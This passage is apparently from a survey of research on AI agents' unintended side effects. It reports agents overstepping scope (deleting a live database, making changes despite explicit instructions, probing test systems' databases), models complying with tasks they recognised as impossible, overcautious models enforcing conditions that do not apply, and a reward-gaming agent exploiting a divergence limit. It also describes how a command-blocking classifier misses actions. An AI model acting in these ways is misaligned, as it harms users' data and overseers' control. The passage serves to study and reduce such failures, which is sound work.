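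Nobody can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student and also served as the default policy. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the agent's divergence from the default policy to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. When they had tried a penalty with a fixed weight, the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything.

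With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used little more, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of pairs, and above the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

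A divergence of ten nats is enough to adopt any behaviour that the default policy gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing in reply to a student. Lengthening the conversation without raising the divergence limit did not make silence rarer, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

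A silent teacher is far from catastrophic, and the experiment covers seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The experiment also does not test the third step of the argument, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. Still, a seemingly strict limit allowed behaviour that almost no teacher would show.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. For example, if three plausible models of the couriers disagree about the vase, the imitator uses the lowest of their three probabilities for each action.

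| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.98 |

The last column adds up to 0.98, and the robot asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.02. If the true model of the couriers is among the plausible ones, the penalty is at least as strong as a penalty for departing from the couriers' actual behavior. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

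The researchers could not test the remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the plausible models, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible. The remedy would also limit an agent whose best ideas are ones that no person would have had.

### Tests of moral and physical common sense

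It makes sense to test a language model's judgement before relying on the model as a judge. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released an early test, ETHICS, in 2020. It contains more than 130,000 short examples, and in many of them the model must judge whether ordinary people would consider an action wrong. The language models of the time had a promising but incomplete ability to predict the answers.

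A year later, some of the same researchers used that ability in Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which they had labelled harmful actions. A language model trained on ETHICS served as an artificial conscience by lowering the value of actions it classified as immoral. Agents with this conscience took fewer harmful actions and still did well in the games. Their own objective had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from using the model's classifications when choosing actions.

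Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts what people in the United States would say about everyday moral questions. Its developers reported in a 2025 journal article that it handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but had limited awareness of other cultures and showed pervasive biases. A household robot that used Delphi to evaluate its actions would be relying on the common sense of people in one country.

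Also in 2025, Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models that control robots recognise dangerous or undesirable situations. The researchers generated these situations from real images and from hospital reports of injuries. Models matched people's judgements most often, 84.3 per cent of the time, when they were given rules that a program had generated and amended. They did worse with rules written by people and with no rules.

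All these tests draw attention to the problem by asking for a judgement. The parcel robot's owner, however, asks for a parcel.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread online in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive because the car has to be there, but the question does not point this out. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question ten times each. Five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5 per cent chose to drive.

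A right answer can come from bad reasoning. In the first round, one model said "drive" because walking burns calories, and growing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk.

Changing the prompt can greatly affect how often a model answers correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with each of several prompts. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. It was right 30 per cent of the time when the prompt described the car and where it was parked, and 85 per cent of the time when the prompt included instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result. The follow-up study *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same instructions worked in all 100 runs on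 a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. But when the instructions were part of longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Agents usually have long prompts, so a reminder that works on its own may fail when given to an agent.

#### Using a condition only when it applies

A model might also answer "drive" because it always prefers the cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore asked questions in pairs. In one version a hidden condition applies, and in the other a small change removes it. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. The researchers measured

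selectivity = P(cautious answer when the condition applies) − P(cautious answer when it does not)

A model that gives the same answer every time, whether "drive" or "walk", scores 0. The table gives results for some of the ten models on 100 pairs that human raters had checked.

| Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
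| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Even so, nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it often enforced conditions that didn't. A robot with this fault would avoid vases but also detour around empty squares.

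Models had the most trouble when something had to be physically present, such as the car at the car wash. When these questions called for the cautious answer, models gave it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of condition. On average, models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

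Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose probabilities they could inspect. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would not affect its answer. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The unstated condition that the car be there acted like a fixed number of points in favour of driving, which a short enough walk could outweigh. A vase is at similar risk if it counts only as a few points against the direct route.

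Twelve planned comparisons tested whether a general prompt, such as an instruction to list the necessary conditions first, improved selectivity. Only one showed an improvement, and it was slight. Another prompt, an instruction to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply conditions that didn't exist in a further 31 per cent of cases. The earlier prompting studies did not include questions without the condition, so their gains may be partly because the prompts made models favour driving in general.

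In the same study, Li and colleagues gave a language-model judge the hidden condition for each pair and asked it to grade answers to both versions. When the condition did not apply, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A judge that saw only the question, the correct answer and the response made no mistakes in 480 cases. So a judge given a list of known hazards may report them even when they are absent.

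#### Noticing the problem and going ahead

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) created 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. They kept the versions on which a strong model failed, so the results do not estimate how often models fail in daily use. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8 per cent of the time.

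The more interesting result is how the models failed.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Never raised the problem | Recognised it but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |

GLM-5.1 recognised the problem fairly often, but complied more often than it refused. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked again, either pointing out the trap or asking about the relevant fact without the task. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the wording of the task suppresses it.

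That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers repeated only the cases in which a model had already recognised the problem, so it isn't surprising that the models had the relevant knowledge. They didn't test the cases in which a model never raised the problem. A prompt telling models to check first whether a task was possible raised scores substantially on the full set, but every request in the set was impossible. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt should also be tested on reasonable requests.

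Neither study tested GPT-6 or the other newest models. Wu and colleagues found that models that were stronger overall avoided more traps, so newer ones may well do better.

### Guidelines as a written prior

AI companies also write documents describing how they want their models to behave. These contain far more explanation than Weld and Etzioni's constraints, and they rely on the model's common sense for what they leave out. A company can write "be careful with destructive actions" without listing databases, backups and vases, because the model has learned what people count as destructive.

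Such text works as a prior about the user. Suppose the guidelines lead a coding agent to assign a 0.9 probability that a user would object to it permanently deleting files the request didn't mention. The user then writes, "I have copies of everything, so clear the whole disk." If a user who wouldn't object is 50 times as likely to write this as one who would, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of an objection to about 0.15, and the agent can go ahead. Without such a message, the agent relies on the prior alone. A rule that no user may override works like a prior probability of 1, which no message can change.

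Developers can include the text in the prompt, train the model on examples that follow it, or have a judge score answers against it and use the scores as a reward. The last two methods put the prior in the network's weights, where nobody can directly check how much of it the model learned.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats misunderstanding a task and executing it badly as separate risks. To limit misunderstandings, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. To limit execution errors, it wants the model to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, adds that an agent should fill in the details of an underspecified instruction while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

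OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. It has more guidance on using judgement in unfamiliar situations, and OpenAI rewrote the part about controlling side effects and telling people about them.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. Under it, Claude should stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. When Claude works for long periods on its own, it should look for ways to keep its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of giving bare rules, hoping Claude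 will extend them to cases nobody listed, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do.

The guidelines describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after it published the constitution. Deleting a volume without confirmation is very close to what the constitution warns against. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, also found that agents made changes in apps that their task did not involve, despite explicit instructions in the prompt.

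### Whether knowing is enough

These results bear on an older dispute about the specification problem, the difficulty of writing an objective that captures what people want. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He thought that, if so, people who had expected this to be very hard should become more optimistic.

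The case for optimism has grown since then. The robot of 2016 had to learn about vases from its reward, whereas a designer today can ask a language model in plain English whether anyone would mind if one broke. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues gave 14 models everyday questions with a hidden condition, and the models answered 84 per cent of them correctly on average. Because a language model learned by imitating people, its default behaviour also resembles what people do, and developers can penalise departures from it. Jiminy Cricket showed that connecting an agent to even a modest judge improves the agent. On this view, the remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as better prompts and checks before risky commands.

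Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand people perfectly well and still pursue something else. Reading novels about broken heirlooms would help the parcel robot predict its owner's reaction, but it would not change the robot's score, so the robot would still break the vase. Cohen and colleagues argue that human habits may not survive strong optimisation for a different reward. Knowledge of what people mind would also help a system that was trying to hide the damage.

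Both sides can accept the car wash results, but neither ignorance nor a conflicting goal explains them well. The models usually have the relevant fact, and telling someone to walk to the car wash serves no obvious competing goal. More likely, a prominent detail, such as a short distance, outweighs a condition that nobody mentioned. Wu and colleagues' cases, in which models recognised a problem but complied anyway, look more like a conflict between goals, perhaps because training had rewarded the models for doing as users ask.

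The optimists and sceptics are partly discussing different systems. The optimists are mostly right about the problem as Amodei and colleagues posed it, because designers no longer need to list everything a robot might break. The sceptics mainly worry about systems trained much harder on an imperfect reward, and tests on everyday questions are weak evidence about those. With existing agents, a developer can at least check whether a harmful action came from missing knowledge, by describing the action to the same model in a fresh conversation and asking whether the user would object. If the answer is no, the model lacked the knowledge. If the answer is yes, the knowledge was available but did not determine the action, and more facts about what people mind are unlikely to help.

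A separate judge makes sense for the same reason. It has no task to finish and no short distance to distract it, and someone asks it directly whether people would object. But pretraining can't give either the judge or the agent local facts, such as which of PocketOS's storage volumes held live data. The agent needed to look that up or ask someone.

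## Deciding when the system should ask

A question can supply missing local facts, but it also takes up someone's time. Suppose the parcel robot can message its owner before it reaches the vase, and that the interruption costs the owner 0.5 points. As before, the detour costs 2 points and breaking a vase that matters to the owner costs 20. If p is the probability that the vase matters, the robot's options have these expected losses:

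- **Break the vase:** 20p
- **Take the detour:** 2
- **Ask:** 0.5 + 2p, because the robot pays for the question and then takes the detour only if the vase matters

Asking is better than breaking the vase when p is above 0.5/18, or about 0.03. It is better than taking the detour when p is below 0.75. The robot should therefore ask when p is between those values.

At p = 0.1, breaking the vase and taking the detour both have an expected loss of 2 points. If the robot knew the answer, its expected loss would be 0.2, so the answer is worth 1.8 points. Decision theorists call this the *value of information*, and the robot should ask whenever it exceeds the cost of the question. In general, if a question costs c, the safe alternative costs d and the harm costs h, asking is best when

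c/(h − d) < p < 1 − c/d

| Situation | Question | Safe alternative | Harm | Asking is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 0.03 to 0.75 |
| The owner is busy | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.06 to 0.5 |
| The owner is giving a speech | 1.8 or more | 2 | 20 | never |
| The vase is irreplaceable | 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 0.0025 to 0.75 |
| The owner can mend the vase | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
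| The only alternative is not to deliver | 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 0.04 to 0.92 |

When asking is more burdensome, the range of probabilities at which the robot should ask narrows from both ends. Irreversible harm extends the range only at the lower end, so the robot should ask about an irreplaceable vase even if it estimates only a 1 in 300 chance that the vase matters. The upper end doesn't move because the choice there is between asking and taking the detour, and neither breaks anything.

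*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rule to language-model agents. Other agents ask when their confidence falls below a threshold, which has to be tuned by hand for each task and may ignore how much is at stake. In 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and beat them by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

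The rule needs good estimates, however. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a version in which a model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed and gave each a probability. It asked a question if it expected the reply to make one interpretation sufficiently more likely. Among the questions that met this threshold, the model's estimates of their value did not correlate with a separate judge's ratings. Agents that were instead given a fixed number of interruptions chose better questions. The tested version measured uncertainty but not possible harm, so it could rate a question about wrapping paper as highly as one about the vase.

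*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test that uses exact values instead of such estimates. In the test, agents solve planning problems in which some facts are known only to a human operator, and a program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

### Choosing a few questions

An office contains hundreds of objects, and a user won't want to answer a question about each one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, developed a planner that asks about only a few. The user specifies some objects the planner may change and some it must leave alone. The planner treats everything else as off limits until the user gives permission.

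The planner first works out which permissions could be useful. It finds the best route it could take if it had permission for everything, and lists what that route would change. It then rules out items on the list in different combinations, finds the best remaining route each time, and adds anything new that route would change. In one example, where a robot has to cross a room to reach a switch, the final list contains a carpet, two boxes and a door. The robot doesn't ask about a third box and another door in the room, because no combination of answers would make it disturb them.

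If the list is still too long, the planner picks the questions that leave it with the least to regret. Suppose the parcel robot can ask about two things, and its only approved route is so long that it scores 0. It could instead:

- cross a rug and push a chair aside, for a score of 7
- cross the rug and go round the chair, for a score of 6
- open a closed door, for a score of 5

For each pair of questions, the planner imagines the answers that would make it most wish it had asked a different pair.

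| Asks about | Worst case | Score | Score with a better pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and chair | it may open the door but not cross the rug | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Chair and door | it may cross the rug and push the chair but not open the door | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Rug and door | it may cross the rug and push the chair | 6 | 7 | 1 |

It therefore asks about the rug and the door. A greedy planner would ask about the rug and the chair, because the shortest route needs both, and would have to take the long route if the owner wanted the rug kept clean.

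Choosing questions by their worst-case score would not work here, because in the worst case the owner says no to everything and the robot scores 0 whatever it asked. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Regan and Boutilier compared regret with worst-case scores for a system that learns a reward function by asking questions. Policies that minimised the maximum regret came much closer to the best possible result than policies that maximised the worst-case score.

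Zhang and colleagues tested their planner on 1,500 layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. Like an exhaustive search, the planner found the questions with the lowest maximum regret, but it took much less time when it could ask several questions. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, and almost any method did well when the robot could ask about nearly all of them. The planner's advantage was greatest when it could ask about four of the ten carpets.

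The planner needs at least one safe route to start with. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that knows of no safe route and must either find one or show that none exists. The robot has a probability that the user will agree to each change. Suppose there are two possible routes. Both cross a rug, then one moves a box and the other opens a door. The user will allow the rug with a probability of 0.5, and the box and the door with a probability of 0.6 each. A robot that starts with the most likely permission asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the rug, it asks only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

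Finding the ideal order of questions takes too long in larger problems. With 14 carpets, it took about 41 seconds of computing per question. Using Zhang and colleagues' faster methods, the robot asked nearly as few questions. Such approximations cannot make the robot less safe, because it still changes only what the user has allowed. But as with the methods that infer preferences, a vase is safe only if the robot's list of features includes it.

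### Learning from feedback, with a limit on the cost

Zhang and colleagues' robot gives up if every route needs a permission that the user refuses. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) wanted a robot that would finish its task anyway, as long as the harm was not dangerous, and learn to cause less harm along the way.

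The *slack* is the most task reward the robot may give up to reduce side effects. For example, the parcel robot scores 6 on the direct route and 4 on the detour. With a slack of 1, it breaks the vase, and with a slack of 2, it takes the detour. Once the robot knows which actions cause harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that would avoid all of them:

slack = best task score − best task score without any harmful action

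If the robot cannot do the task without harm, the user has to choose the slack. The user may find this easier than choosing a penalty weight, because slack is measured in the units of the task, such as minutes of delay. But the robot will use all its slack even if the last few minutes prevent almost no harm.

To find out which actions cause harm, the robot can use several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | How it works | Main drawback |
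|---|---|---|
| Random queries | a person gives the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | people rarely know the exact penalty |
| Approval | a person accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | the answer does not show how severe the harm is |
| Corrections | a person watches and stops the robot when it does something wrong | someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | a person does the task and the robot compares its own plan | the robot learns nothing about situations the person never met |
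| Exploration | the robot tries actions and receives penalties | it may cause real harm unless it practises in a simulator |

The robot then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has judged. If it learns that people object when it pushes a box over one rug, it can avoid similar rugs without asking again.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tried this in simulations of a robot pushing a box past rugs and a car driving past puddles. Learning from corrections took the fewest examples. Random queries and approval from a person who rejected even mild harm both greatly reduced side effects after 500 questions. Demonstrations were less reliable. Giving the robot more slack tended to reduce harm further while slowing the task only slightly.

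The parcel robot's owner loses 0.5 points per question, so 500 questions would lose 250 points, as many as 125 detours. Learning this way therefore makes sense only for a robot that will do the job many times. The feedback also helped much less when the researchers left the type of floor out of the box-pushing robot's description of the world, because the robot then couldn't distinguish pushing a box over a rug from pushing one over bare floor.

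### UnderSpecBench: coding agents that guess

A coding agent can ask about anything it can put into words, so it doesn't need a list of features. UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether agents ask when they should. It has 69 families of tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

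The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each family, or 2,208 prompts in all. The system the agent worked on and the correct action stayed the same, while the instructions varied in three ways:

- **Intent** (four levels): how clearly the instruction states what to do
- **Target** (four levels): whether it names one object or uses a phrase such as "the old one" that could fit several
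- **Possible damage** (two levels): whether a mistake would stay within a development system or spread through a shared or live one

After each run, a program checked what had changed. The run counted as a safe success if the agent had done what the user intended and nothing more. If the agent acted but the run was not a safe success, it had changed the wrong object, exceeded the scope of the request, or both. The table shows the average results as each part of the instruction went from its clearest or least dangerous level to the opposite extreme.

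| What varied | Agent acted | Safe success, when it acted | Wrong target, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Possible damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Agents could often work out a vague intent when the target was clear, but they had no good way to guess a missing target. If an instruction to delete a branch could refer to any of four, an agent that picks at random is wrong 75 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.5 points for asking, a question is worthwhile if the penalty for deleting the wrong branch is more than about 0.67 points. Yet when targets were vaguest, the agents still acted in about six runs out of ten.

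They also hardly reacted to the possible damage, although an agent should ask about less likely mistakes when the harm would be more serious. This comparison is somewhat weaker than the others because it has only two levels of damage, but all five combinations of model and software reacted nearly as little.

How often an agent asked depended on the model and on its *harness*, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all runs.

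| Harness and model | Asked | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
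| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 1.7% | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, but does not mention that this range excludes runs in which the agent did not act. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and also overstepped most often. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would probably have ranked it first. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked far more often and overstepped in far fewer runs, but when it acted, it overstepped just as often as DeepSeek. Asking seems to have reduced harm by making it act less often, without making its remaining actions any safer.

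Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a built-in tool for asking the user questions. They suspect such a tool is why Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but the model overstepped in about a third of runs in both. The extra questions in Codex mostly replaced runs that would have ended in OpenCode with a plan, a trial run or a safe action. A question is still more useful than an unexplained stop, because the user can answer it. The benchmark classifies only the agent's final message, so it does not show how well agents use the answers.

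How often agents exceeded their scope also depended on the type of system. The rate was 77.2 per cent in runs that involved infrastructure and monitoring, 59.8 per cent in those that involved deploying software or directing traffic, and at most 37.6 per cent for any other type. A change to a shared system can affect much more than the object the user named, so Ji and colleagues advise keeping a person involved in such work.

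None of the models was among the strongest available in July 2026, and stronger ones may well ask more sensibly. The agents also worked in simulated systems with all permission prompts switched off, so the figures do not predict how often accidents happen in companies that require confirmation. Other researchers have found similar behavior, though. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten language models asked too rarely, especially late in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details when they should have asked for them.

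Telling a model to ask more does not necessarily help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. The trained model beat larger ones on three sets of ambiguous questions. A mistake in those tests meant only a wrong answer, so the results do not show whether the model would ask more readily before deleting something.

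### When people stop reading the questions

An agent that asks about everything can be unsafe as well as annoying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and a newer figure, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97 per cent.

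Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh, and fatigue made them more likely to miss it. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

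This changes the calculation for the parcel robot, which assumed that the owner's answers were reliable. Suppose the owner, when the vase matters, stops the robot only 13.6 per cent of the time and otherwise approves the direct route without thinking. The expected loss from asking is then

0.5 + p × (0.136 × 2 + 0.864 × 20) ≈ 0.5 + 17.6p

At p = 0.1, asking loses about 2.3 points, while breaking the vase or taking the detour loses 2. Asking is not the best option at any value of p. The owner would have to catch more than about 28 per cent of harmful plans for asking to be worthwhile. Each unnecessary question can therefore make later ones less valuable.

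An agent may always need to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent defers to its mentor less over time, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. The two results presumably rest on different assumptions about what the agent may encounter.

Anthropic responded by having a separate model check the agent's commands and block the risky ones. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest matching name, the classifier should block the deletion, because the job may belong to someone else. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or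 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless commands but missed 17 per cent of only 52 real actions that users had not authorised. It usually identified the missed actions as dangerous but counted a loosely related request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission. In the later experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product and reported these results itself, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 per cent is large.

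Users also seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests to run individual commands. They probably rejected some of those plans because of their quality, not their safety. Even so, asking someone once about the whole plan may use their attention better than asking 50 times about its steps. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

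## Testing for side effects nobody listed

Asking questions and blocking risky commands both reduce harm, but developers still need to know how much harm remains, and the task score doesn't measure it. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to write a script to add one file's contents to another. The user wants to be able to run the script repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent's script copies the text and then empties the source file, so there is nothing left to add next time. The agent passes because the merged file is correct, even though the user never asked it to change the source file.

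A test for harmful success therefore needs two checks, one for the task and one for everything else.

### Comparing the world before and after

The most direct method is to record the state of the world before and after a run and list the differences. SafeLife did something similar with green cells. This is easier in software, because a program can copy a whole test system. Qu and colleagues calculate a short fingerprint of every file before and after each run, and the fingerprint changes if the file's contents change. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and compare the databases behind them before and after a run.

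An isolated test system also makes it easier to choose a baseline. Nobody else is using the system, so the agent probably caused any unexpected change. If a file goes missing in a live office, a colleague might have deleted it.

However, a comparison of files misses some harms. An agent that opens a list of passwords leaves the list unchanged. An agent might also give everyone access to a private folder and remove the access before the run ends. Qu and colleagues therefore log the agent's actions as well. They record its shell commands and also the events its own software reports, because many agents have built-in tools for reading and editing files that bypass the shell. Their definition of overstepping covers both kinds of evidence:

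overstepping = unauthorised AND (changes something OR reads something sensitive)

Some of the listed differences are harmless, since an agent that fixes a program has to change some files and may leave temporary ones behind. Qu and colleagues write specific checks in advance, such as whether the agent deleted the only copy of some live passwords. Lia and Dipta also use a general rule, which flags any change in an app that the task did not require. Specific checks are easier to get right but find only the harms someone anticipated, while a general rule can catch unexpected harms but may also flag harmless changes. It seems sensible to score agents with specific checks and have a person read the full list of differences for a sample of runs.

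The checks need testing too. Qu and colleagues wrote scripts that imitate a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without triggering any check, and if the overeager script triggered checks that the cautious one did not. A person then reviewed 50 runs and found that the checks had missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all in one of the 24 scenario types.

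### Hiding the check and the boundary

An agent that can read the harm check can treat it as one more requirement, so Chen and colleagues run their check only after the agent has finished. Li and colleagues locked their test files. This seems to have been wise, because all six models they tested probed the test system, for example by trying to open its databases.

The wording of a request can also reveal what the tester is looking for. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. They gave both versions to Claude Code running each of three models. The table shows how often the agent overstepped.

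| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent as a result for Claude Code, but the model in that test was GLM-4.6, not a Claude model. The increase amounts to 13 of the 76 hand-picked scenarios. When the researchers also varied features such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1 per cent in one repetition and 6.6 per cent in another. The statement probably reduces overstepping, since the rate fell for all three models, but its usual effect may be much smaller than the effect shown in the table.

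A test that states the boundary therefore mostly measures whether an agent respects a boundary it has been given. The result gives users a reason to state the scope whenever they can. But they will forget some things, and an agent can still ignore what they do state, as the Replit agent did when it deleted data despite an explicit instruction.

### Keeping the request harmless and the world realistic

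The request should be one that an ordinary user might make, with a safe way to carry it out. A malicious request would test whether the agent refuses, and instructions planted in a file by an attacker would test whether it resists attack.

An agent that refuses harmful requests can still cause harm while carrying out coding tasks. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *SABER* that GPT-5.4 complied with none of the requests in HarmBench, an established set of harmful prompts. On the paper's own 716 coding tasks, however, all 13 models tested, including GPT-5.4, committed harmful violations more than 54 per cent of the time, and none completed more than 31.0 per cent of the tasks safely.

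Those figures aren't accident rates, because they combine three kinds of SABER task, and only the last two are relevant here. In the first, the project contains malicious instructions. In the second, nothing is malicious, but the agent can take a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the third, the request sounds reasonable until the agent reads a warning in the project's notes or settings. Resetting a database is routine during development but disastrous on a live system, so the agent has to find out whether the system is live.

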